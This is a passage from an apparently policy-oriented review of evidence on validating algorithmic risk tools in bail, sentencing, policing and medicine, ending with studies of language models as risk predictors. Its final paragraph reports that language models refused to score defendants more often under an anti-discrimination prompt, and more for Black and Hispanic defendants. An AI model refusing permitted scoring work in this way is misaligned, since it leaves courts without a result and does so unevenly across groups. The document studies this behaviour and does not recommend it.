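Coston applied the test to COMPAS, with rearrest within two years as the intended outcome. The score did not pass when compared on being under 25, and it narrowly missed passing on being Black, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025. Another example was a model that used law school applicants' test scores and college grades, and was meant to predict whether they would get above-median grades in their first year. It passed for gender but failed badly for race. For 91% of the students, the model's error was smaller in predicting race than in predicting any measure of academic success.

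The 91% is less alarming than it looks, because 93% of the students were white. A score with no information, converted the same way, would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median first-year grades, so its guess about race would be closer to the truth for every white student. Converting the score separately for each outcome corrects miscalibration, but an outcome that most people share is still easier to guess than one that splits them evenly. The COMPAS result for age has the same weakness. Even among the tenth of defendants with the highest scores, only a third were under 25, so guessing that a defendant is 25 or older is usually right.

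The AUC does not depend on the base rate in this way, but it is also concerning. The law school model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. For COMPAS it was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. Some overlap is expected, because young people reoffend more often, and Coston accepts that a valid score can correlate with a forbidden trait. But if a score identifies young people almost as well as it identifies people who will be rearrested, a court should ask how much it adds to age and past convictions. Earlier studies found that simple models using only age and past offences performed about as well as more complex ones.

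If arrests are a bad proxy for crime, a tool could pass the test by predicting arrests far better than it predicts race and still predict crime poorly. But the test takes little work, and a deployer can run it on the data it already has for an ordinary validation study.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a court detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Selective Labels Problem* that this makes prediction tools hard to evaluate, because outcomes are known only for the people judges chose to release, and judges don't choose them at random.

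Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants and detain the other 400. Of those released, 120 reoffend, so a validation study would report a rate of 20%. But the court will score all 1,000 and needs to know how many of them would reoffend if released. That number could be anywhere from 120 (12%), if none of the detained people would reoffend, to 520 (52%), if all of them would. The records are consistent with any rate in this range. The width of the range always equals the share of people whose outcomes are missing, here 40 percentage points.

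Only an assumption or new evidence can narrow this range. Judges try to detain the riskier defendants, so it may be reasonable to assume that the detained are between one and two times as risky as the released. Then between 80 and 160 of the 400 detained would have reoffended, and the overall rate would be between 20% and 28%. The deployer has to defend this assumption. It may be wrong if the courts also detain people who can't afford bail, because those people may be less risky than the ones released.

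The same arithmetic applies to positive predictive value. Suppose the tool flags 300 of the 1,000 defendants. Judges released 100 of the 300, and 40 of those reoffended, so the study reports a predictive value of 40%. The true figure is between 13% and 80%, depending on how many of the other 200 would have reoffended if released. If those 200 were one to two times as likely to reoffend as the 100 who were released, the true figure is between 40% and 67%.

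The New Mexico study of the PSA is a milder case. If the 17% of cases not listed as released stayed in jail throughout, the new-arrest rate among people who could be rearrested was 23.5%, not 19.5%. If the courts had released everybody, the rate would have been between 19.5% (if none of the detained people had been rearrested) and 36.5% (if all of them had). It would have been between 23.5% and 27.5% if the detained people were one to two times as likely to be rearrested as those released, and this range is narrow enough to be useful. Researchers can't calculate such ranges from the COMPAS data because, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes, the data don't clearly show who was in jail before trial.

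Missing outcomes can also hide differences between groups. Coston and colleagues cite research on consumer loans, where a lender can observe repayment only for the people it lends to. In that research, the differences between groups in a model's predictions were much smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

### What lenient judges reveal

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Some judges still release many more people than others, so researchers can observe outcomes for defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained.

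Suppose the figures above come from a strict judge, and a lenient colleague in the same court sees a similar mix of defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 210 of them reoffend. The outcomes for the other 100 are missing, so between 210 and 310 of the 1,000 would reoffend if all were released. The same range applies to the strict judge's 1,000 defendants. Of those, 120 are already known to have reoffended, so the other 90 to 190 would be among the 400 whom the strict judge detained. The detained defendants are therefore between 1.1 and 2.4 times as likely to reoffend as the released ones. The assumption of one to two times was about right, if slightly low.

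The comparison can also test a tool. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, removes the 300 with the highest scores, and counts how many of the remaining 600 reoffended. If the number is clearly below the strict judge's 120, the tool was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to detain, and the analyst did not have to guess any outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach in a 2018 study that simulated gains over judges' bail decisions. Strictly, the test evaluates the lenient judge and the tool together, because the judge had already detained 100 people without regard to the score.

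The method depends on several assumptions:

- Assignment really is random. If serious cases tend to go to strict judges, the two groups of defendants differ and the subtraction is meaningless. Comparing the judges' defendants by age, charge and record is a partial check.
- Judges affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining people. If the lenient judge also orders weekly phone calls and these reduce offending, the rates for the two judges are not comparable.
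- The most lenient judge releases nearly everybody. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with cases where decision makers agree with one another. If every judge detains the same kind of defendant, no comparison between judges will reveal what such people would have done. The paper suggests treating that agreement as information when it reflects expertise, but judges can also agree because they share a prejudice.

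To describe the people on the borderline, analysts often also assume that the lenient judge would have released everybody the strict judge did. The lenient judge released 300 more people than the strict one, and 90 more reoffended, so under this assumption the reoffending rate among the additional people is 30%. But a judge who is lenient overall may be harsher on drink-drivers. The 300 is then the number of people only the lenient judge would release minus the number only the strict judge would release. Some analysts need only a weaker condition, roughly that each defendant is more likely to go free, on average, with the more lenient judges. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses how even this can fail when judges interpret the same evidence differently.

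Many deployers can't use the method, such as a small county with one judge or a welfare office that applies one rule to everyone. They have to report the wide range or find another source of outcome data.

### A warning that works looks like a false alarm

Detention removes the outcome from the records, while milder responses leave a record of what happened after the intervention. Suppose a tool flags 100 victims of domestic abuse, 40 of whom would suffer serious violence again if nobody intervened. The police give all 100 extra protection, which prevents the violence in 20 of those 40 cases. The records show the other 20, so the tool's positive predictive value appears to be 20%, although it would have been 40% without the protection. More effective protection would lower the apparent value further. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026)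 adds that police data usually omit interventions, so a case that officers defused looks as if it had always been low risk.

Most police forces in England and Wales use a form called DASH to predict serious repeat abuse in domestic cases. An officer goes through a questionnaire with the victim, then uses the answers and their own judgement to grade the risk as standard, medium or high. Victims graded high-risk get help that may include safety planning, housing and support in obtaining court orders. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) summarises research on roughly 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester between 2014 and 2019. The outcome was another call to the police within 12 months that involved serious violence or a sexual offence. The officers' grades had an AUC of 0.515 and missed 89% of the cases in which serious abuse recurred. Turner, Medina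 and Brown also found officers' predictions to be little better than random.

Those results could mean that officers predict badly or that they protect people well. Black and colleagues found that, in the Manchester data, pressing criminal charges reduced violent repeat abuse by about 5 percentage points, or nearly 40%, but the risk assessment and the help that followed had no detectable effect. This is evidence against the second explanation, because protection that prevents little violence can't have made many correct warnings look wrong.

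A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. The AUC and the miss rate imply that officers gave a high grade to about 11% of the cases in which abuse recurred and 8% of the others. With a base rate of about 13%, that is 15 correct flags and 71 apparent false alarms per 1,000 cases. If protection had prevented half of the violence among flagged victims, 15 of those apparent false alarms would have been correct flags, and the AUC would rise to only about 0.57.

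In *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) adjust for the problem with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how much an intervention changed the risk in each case, given everything on record about it. From these estimates they work out what would probably have happened without the intervention. They can't compare strict and lenient officers instead, because forces don't assign officers to incidents at random. According to Grogger's account of an earlier stage of the work, the correction turned some false alarms into correct predictions, as expected. Performance was still low, and in some cases worse than chance.

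The earlier slides also suggest why. Officers put too much weight on injuries and threats to kill. They overlooked the perpetrator's problems with alcohol or drugs, which did predict repeat abuse and were present in nearly 40% of incidents.

This kind of correction assumes that, among cases that look the same on record, chance determines which ones get an intervention. But Grogger and colleagues also find that the more skilled officers improve their predictions with information that the questionnaire doesn't capture. If some of that information is also missing from the police records, officers may be intervening in cases that are worse than they look on paper, and the correction would then be too small. Even so, the rough calculation above suggests that these predictions would be good only if the correction were much too small.

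### A prediction that makes itself true

The opposite problem can arise when a hospital reserves a burdensome treatment for patients with a good outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everybody wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefit most.

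In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. Before the hospital uses the model, it treats the fast-growing group, and a validation study would find an AUC of 0.60. Once the hospital uses the model and stops treating that group, 20 more patients die. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, so anyone monitoring it would think the model had improved. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 in this way, without extreme treatment effects.

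The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose 100 patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 have a 10% risk, and doctors use the model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Fifteen people avoid a heart attack, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

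How to read a change in AUC therefore depends on who got the treatment before the model and who gets it now. For a simple case, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations:

| Patients the model selects for treatment | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everybody treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
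| Those with a bad predicted outcome | Everybody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a bad predicted outcome | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that every patient previously got the same care, and that the mix of patients has not changed. Real deployments rarely meet all three conditions, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model deployed without proper testing did harm. The table still shows that an AUC measured after deployment can't by itself establish that a tool is safe.

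Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it has not affected outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. In the heart attack example, the model predicts a 30% risk for the high-risk group, but only 15% have a heart attack because the model led to effective treatment. The model therefore looks badly miscalibrated.

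This makes routine recalibration dangerous. If the hospital lowers the model's predictions to match the new records, the high-risk patients get a predicted risk of 15%. If it treats only people above 20%, it would then stop prescribing them the drug, and their risk would return to 30%. Coston and colleagues describe the same problem in child welfare. A tool trained on past outcomes predicts low risk for families that did well because an investigation led to help, and it then recommends against investigating similar families.

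### What to require

A validation study can't fully repair any of these faults, but a deployer can disclose them and show how much they matter. As a proposal based on the evidence above, the deployer should have to present:

- the event it wants to predict, the recorded event it uses instead, and the known errors in that record, including whether they differ between groups
- results for a second outcome with different sources of error, where one exists
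- the score's AUC for traits it should not be predicting, such as race or youth, next to its AUC for the outcome
- the number of people with no recorded outcome, the decision that caused the gap, and how their scores compare with everybody else's
- the base rate and positive predictive value as ranges, first with no assumption about the missing people and then with a stated assumption and the reasons for it
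- what staff did for people at each score during the follow-up period, and whether the tool is meant to predict the risk with or without that help.

Once a tool is in use, successful interventions will lead to fewer bad outcomes than the tool predicted among the people it flagged. A regulator should not treat this calibration gap alone as a failure, and the deployer should not recalibrate the tool to remove it. Running the tool before deployment without showing anyone its scores gives a better baseline, because nobody can act on them. For later checks, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing their patients' outcomes.

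As with a confidence interval, the width of a range matters only if the deployer's threshold falls inside it. If the positive predictive value is between 40% and 67%, a deployer that requires at least 35% can go ahead, but one that requires 50% needs more outcome data first.

Sometimes the range is too wide to support any decision. An employer that hires 50 of 1,000 applicants never sees how the other 950 would have done the job, so without further assumptions, the range for the share of all applicants who would succeed is at least 95 percentage points wide. A study of the 50 people hired may show that the score ranks employees well, but that is weak evidence that it ranks applicants well. To learn more, the employer would have to hire a few people whom the tool ranked low and see how they perform.

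## Whether accurate scores lead to better decisions

A tool can pass every test described so far and still leave a court's decisions no better than before. Those tests compare scores with outcomes, but the public benefits only if the scores lead judges, doctors or officials to make better decisions.

### Three separate claims

Someone who recommends a tool may be claiming that its scores predict the outcome, that they predict it better than the people who now decide, or that those people decide better when they see the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organize their review around these three claims and point out that settling one does not settle the others.

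Suppose that in each of two courts, 200 of every 1,000 defendants would reoffend if released, and the jail has room for 200 people. The table shows how many of the 200 people in jail would have reoffended:

| Who chooses the 200 | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery | 40 | 40 |
| The tool alone | 60 | 60 |
| Judges without the tool | 70 | 50 |
| Judges with the tool | 80 | 50 |

The tool predicts equally well in both courts, so a validation study would find the same accuracy in each. In court A, the tool is less accurate than the judges but still improves their decisions, perhaps because it picks up patterns in old records that they miss. In court B, it is more accurate than the judges, but they ignore it, so their decisions don't change.

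Choosing the right people is also not enough if the court's response does little for them. A risk score estimates what will happen without an intervention. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four groups: those who would not reoffend with or without cash bail, those who would reoffend either way, those who would reoffend only without bail, and those who would reoffend only with it. Two defendants might both have a 40% risk if released without bail, while bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% and the second one's only to 38%. They would get the same score, but the court would have little reason to set bail for the second.

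### Comparing scores with judges

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail decisions in New York, which relied on differences in leniency between judges. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. In the simulation, crime (mainly missed hearings) fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime.

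According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges in that study had the most trouble with risky defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges did, which suggests that some of their errors came from inconsistency.

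These gains were estimated as if a court followed the model in every case, and no court in the study did. Judges may also have aims other than preventing crime, so some of their apparent mistakes may be deliberate. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because bail law limits judges to considering the risk of flight or rearrest. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing their decisions with the model's where they made such mistakes gave better results, but whether replacing every decision was better depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime.

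Laboratory studies give mixed results. In one, volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, but they learned after each case whether they had been right. Volunteers without that feedback did considerably worse. Judges seldom get such feedback, and they must also sift through police reports and victims' statements that the volunteers never saw.

A simple tool can also make worse decisions than a judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool and the county's matrix recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while a judge who did not see the recommendation set it for 25%. Following the tool in every case would have led to more needless bail without clearly reducing the number of people released who went on to offend. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried a wide range of weights for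 these two kinds of error, needless bail and missed offences, and found none at which the tool was clearly better than the judge. For violent offences, the judge was clearly better even if needless bail counted only about a third as much as a missed offence.

The New York result doesn't apply to the PSA because it concerned a different kind of model, different judges and a simulated rule that jailed a chosen share of defendants. In Dane County, the local matrix helped make the recommendations harsh, and another county could use the same scores with a milder matrix.

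### What judges did with the scores

The Dane County data come from the first randomised trial of such a tool in a working court, which Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran from 2017 to 2019. The official setting bail saw the PSA scores and recommendation in only half of first hearings, chosen at random.

Randomisation makes it possible to compare errors even though nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done without it. Suppose each half of the cases has 1,000 defendants and the judge sets cash bail for 250 of them. Of the 750 released without bail, 150 reoffend in the half without scores and 140 in the half with scores. Because the cases were divided at random, the two halves should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend without bail. If ten fewer of them were released in the half with scores, the judge must have set bail for about ten more of them, and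 so for about ten fewer people who would not have reoffended. Both kinds of error fell by about ten, and this comparison does not require knowing how many people would have reoffended in total.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled, and found no significant change in either kind of error. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 76% of cases when the judge saw it and in 70% when the judge didn't. A county that measured only the 76% would have greatly overestimated the tool's influence.

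*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that showing officials a pretrial risk assessment moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% were released without cash bail when the official saw the score, compared with 58% when the official didn't. But the share of all defendants who committed a new offence before their cases closed did not differ significantly, at 28% when the official saw the score and 27% otherwise. Missed hearings, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

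If the full trial had about 4,700 cases, as the 40% figure implies, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in new offences that runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.5. The null result therefore rules out a benefit as large as the one in the New York simulation, but not a small one.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also have deterred very few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave without bail but not with it. If so, even a perfect tool could not have cut misconduct by more than about 5 percentage points.

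*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, reported signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men deemed risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant effect on errors for either sex, so deployers should be wary of acting on subgroup results from preliminary data.

The lab's second trial, in four Utah counties, covers 9,855 cases. Judges there decide from paper files without a hearing. Imai and colleagues show that the judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Judges released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they did not see the PSA and 24% when they did. Even when they saw it, they set cash bail in 46% of the cases where it recommended release. Imai and colleagues don't conclude that the PSA improved decisions, because the answer depends on how bad one thinks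 cash bail is compared with a new offence. The worse one thinks cash bail is, the better the decisions made with the PSA look.

In trials of the same formula, the Wisconsin judge was more lenient than its recommendations and the Utah judges were harsher. Officials in another state can't assume from either trial that the tool would shift their own judges' decisions in the same direction.

### Sentencing in Virginia

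In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines to help judges keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the score's influence by comparing people just on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion from custody. These people are nearly alike, so any difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

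The cut-off shows that judges noticed the score, but not whether using it made Virginia better off. To test that, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Custody fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high scores, so the total stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although putting riskier people in prison should have reduced it. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

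Part of the explanation is that judges had a different aim from the one the tool was built for. Young people reoffend more, so they score higher, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The tool raised young defendants' chance of custody by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Evidence on accuracy can't settle whether the judges were wrong to resist, because that is a question about punishment.

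Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended sentence, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame if they were lenient and the person reoffended.

The wider literature is more favourable but weaker. In a 2019 review of 22 observational studies, Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues found that courts and agencies that used such tools locked up fewer people (an odds ratio of 0.63) and saw less reoffending (0.85). For example, these ratios would correspond to a fall in incarceration from 40% to about 30%, and in reoffending from 30% to about 27%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. Courts often adopt a tool along with other reforms, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't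 separate the tool's effects from those of a new bail law or a more lenient prosecutor. The randomised trial in Wisconsin avoided that problem and found no improvement.

### Why the same tool helps one judge and not another

Judges differ widely in how well they override algorithms, and averages can obscure this. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in one US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

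The better judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. For example, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. But the study covers only 62 judges, and only about six were in the successful group. It supports recording and reviewing overrides rather than banning them, because a ban would also stop the judges whose overrides improve decisions.

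*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) found that judges varied widely in how often they followed the tool's recommendations. When it recommended release, 15% of judges agreed less than 40% of the time and 22% agreed more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed the recommendations released over three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending. This is good evidence that the stricter judges were detaining many people needlessly, but weaker evidence that the scores improved decisions, because a judge who released as many people without any tool might have done equally well.

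A recommendation can affect a decision more than the prediction behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, uses a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges face less serious consequences for a decision that goes wrong if they followed a recommendation. Judges responded differently, and in an earlier version of the paper Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. An agency that changes the matrix it uses to turn scores into recommendations is therefore changing the intervention, even if the scoring formula stays the same.

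Outside pressure also affects whether judges follow an algorithm's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to their usual rate, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

### How much proof to demand before use

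Researchers disagree about what a deployer should have to prove. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that introducing a tool is a change of policy, so agencies should judge it by its effects on decisions and outcomes. They also ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. *Against Predictive Optimization*, by four of the same researchers (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan), goes further and challenges the legitimacy of using predictions about individuals to make consequential decisions about them. On that view, a higher AUC would not make such a decision acceptable.

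Others think this sets the bar too high, because nobody holds unaided judgement to the same standard. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan describe judges who treat similar defendants differently and make predictable mistakes. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, argue that public spending on such tools can produce benefits at no net cost to the government. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* argues that there is little scientific evidence that these tools increase detention and racial disparities. On this view, a tool that beats current practice should go into use, since waiting for perfect evidence prolongs a worse system.

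Unaided judges make harmful errors, as the New York simulation and the RAND study indicate, so refusing a tool is not automatically the safe choice. But the argument from current practice usually compares the tool's predictions with judges' decisions, and courts rarely let a tool decide. The Virginia and Wisconsin studies made the relevant comparison, between judges with the tool and the same judges without it, and neither found a gain in public safety. The infinite return also depends on benefits that those studies didn't find.

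Most of the dispute disappears if "beating current practice" means that decisions made with the tool are better than decisions made without it, because that is evidence of benefit. The remaining question is who bears the risk while that evidence is missing, and the answer should depend on what the tool can do to people. The deployer should have to show that the tool improves decisions before using it where it can lead to detention, a longer sentence or the loss of a benefit. If the tool can only lead to an offer of help or a lighter restriction, the deployer could start with evidence that the scores are valid and watch for harm.

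Some people object in principle to locking anyone up for what they might do, however good the forecast. No trial can settle that objection, so legislators should decide the question openly before an agency buys a tool. The Virginia judges' leniency towards the young reflects a milder form of the same objection, and it affected the results whether or not the tool's designers agreed with it.

Requiring evidence of benefit is realistic, because some trials have already provided it. Mohler (2015) tested computer forecasts of where crime would happen in a field experiment. The forecasts predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a police analyst did. Patrols that followed them reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analyst had no significant effect. The experiment therefore tested both accuracy and benefit, although it concerned places, not people. Liu and colleagues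 cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite a job-placement trial in which caseworkers largely ignored the tool's advice. In the two successful trials, staff had a useful way to act on the information.

### Designs a deployer could use

The simplest design is the one used in Wisconsin, where the decision maker sees the score in a randomly chosen set of cases. It needs only a small software change and doesn't require anyone to follow the tool. The deployer then compares decisions and outcomes between the cases where the score was shown and those where it wasn't.

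In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) warn that this design can give a wrong estimate of the effect of full use. In the Wisconsin data they examined, a single judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees scores half the time may ignore them, and the trial would then understate their effect. The judge may also apply what they learn from the scores to the other cases, which narrows the gap between the groups. Raji and Liu add that people may stop responding when a tool flags too many cases or when they see it make mistakes, so the threshold a deployer picks for the trial can change the result.

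Their remedy is to randomise decision makers as well as cases. Some judges might see scores in every case, some in half and some in none. A court needs a fair number of judges for this, because with only two or three in each group, one unusually strict judge could account for the whole difference between groups.

Staggered introduction suits a state or a hospital group. A state with twelve courthouses could draw lots for the order and start three of them every six months. Researchers would compare the courts that had started with those still waiting in the same months, so they would not mistake the effect of a new law or a crime wave that hit all the courts for an effect of the tool. Every judge in a court works under the same rules, and every court eventually gets the tool unless the early results are bad. The weakness is again the small number of units, so the order has to be random. If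 the most enthusiastic courts go first, it will be hard to separate their enthusiasm from the tool's effect.

An agency that already uses a tool can compare people just above and just below a cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did. This costs almost nothing, but it measures only the recommendation's effect on borderline cases.

All of these designs need many cases when the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in new offences from 27% to 25%, a trial would need about 7,500 cases in each group. Effects on decisions are larger and appear sooner, so a deployer could learn within months whether staff respond to the scores at all. If they don't, there is no reason to expect better outcomes, and the trial can stop early.

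### What the deployer should have to present

The following is a proposal drawn from this evidence. Before full use, a deployer would have to present:

- a statement of which of the three claims it relies on, with separate evidence for each
- the decisions its staff make now, how they compare with the tool's recommendations when staff can't see them, and what is known about the errors of both
- evidence that the response to a high score, such as bail or extra supervision, changes the outcome
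- for any use that can cost people their liberty or livelihood, a randomised or staggered comparison of decisions and outcomes with and without the tool, including the smallest effect it could have detected
- the results for each decision maker as well as the average, with a record of overrides, the reasons for them and how they turned out.

Nobody can measure a tool's effect on decisions until somebody uses it. A regulator could therefore permit a trial, with a fixed end date and rules for stopping early, once the tool has passed the checks on its predictions. Small counties could pool their cases, as they could for validation, or rely on a trial from a place with similar judges, a similar matrix and a similar response to high scores.

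## When the predictor is a language model or keeps changing

Every test described so far assumes that the tool in use is the one researchers tested. A points formula such as the PSA meets that assumption, because anyone who applies the same printed sheet to the same record gets the same score. An agency can now paste a case file into a language model and ask it to estimate the risk of reoffending. The tool then consists of the model, the prompt (the written instructions sent with the file), the settings and the file, and a change in any of them can change the score.

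Nobody chose a language model's predictors, either. Static-99R has ten chosen items, and a defence lawyer can dispute each one, whereas a language model's answer can depend on anything in the file, including a name, a spelling mistake or how much the officer wrote. The only practical way to find out what affects the answer is by experiment, for example by changing the name and scoring the file again.

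### The same case, scored twice

A language model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same file can get an estimate of 12% in the morning and 17% in the afternoon. Suppliers usually offer a setting, called temperature, that controls this randomness. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that setting it to zero does not remove the need for repeat tests, since rounding differences and unannounced updates can still change the output. Some systems also return a stored answer to a repeated request, which makes a model look more consistent than it is.

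*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) measured the variation in forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Repeat runs typically moved a forecast by about 2 percentage points, but DeepSeek was much less stable. Its forecast jumped between 0% and 100% for 21% of the trials checked, and its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 over six runs, so a single run could have been misleading.

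A variation of 2 points between runs can change a decision when someone's score is near the threshold. Suppose a prison service flags people at 15%, and one man's scores average 14% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, he has a 31% chance of being flagged on any single run. A man who averages 10% with the same standard deviation has less than a 1% chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that verdicts also changed near the cut-off in Jev, a model that judged whether chemistry answers met set criteria. About 3% of its verdicts changed over five runs, and all of those had an average probability within 10 points of the 50% cut-off.

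Averaging nine runs would cut the first man's chance of being flagged from 31% to about 7%. The deployer would have to set the number of runs in advance, or staff could keep rerunning a case until they got the score they wanted.

Summary statistics can hide how often a model's rating changes between runs. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), DeepSeek's averaged marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.992, yet repeat runs gave exactly the same mark only 72% of the time. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that marked 435 exams four times. Only 49% of the students got the same total every time, although most differences were small. A deployer should report the share of people whose rating changes between runs, as well as the average agreement.

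### Language models against people and COMPAS

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) tested language models on the Florida court records behind the COMPAS dispute. The largest model correctly predicted in 63% of cases whether the defendant would reoffend, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on 1,000 of these defendants, 47.6% of whom were rearrested within two years. They gave the models the same short descriptions that an earlier study had given to untrained volunteers. On average, the models were less accurate than COMPAS by under 2 percentage points, and the best model came close to COMPAS only when the prompt stated the defendant's race. All three predicted reoffending more often than it occurred, especially for Hispanic defendants.

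The models' predictions matched the volunteers' 83% to 87% of the time, but matched those of COMPAS only 60% to 67% of the time. A judge who wants a second opinion may learn less from a language model than from a points formula, because the model tends to make the same guesses as a layperson. The models were more accurate when given the COMPAS scores, and sometimes more accurate than the volunteers.

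Changes that should have made no difference had large effects. Adding a photograph to the file generally led the models to predict fewer reoffenders and made them more accurate. A blank placeholder image or a photograph of a random person had much the same effect, so the models were responding more to the presence of an image than to its content. Mallari and colleagues also tested a standard instruction to ignore race and treat discrimination as illegal. GPT-4o mostly did as well or better with it, but Llama predicted far fewer reoffenders and became less accurate. The instruction also made the models refuse to answer more often, and refusals were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants. A refusal leaves the court with no score, a kind of missing data that a points formula doesn't produce.

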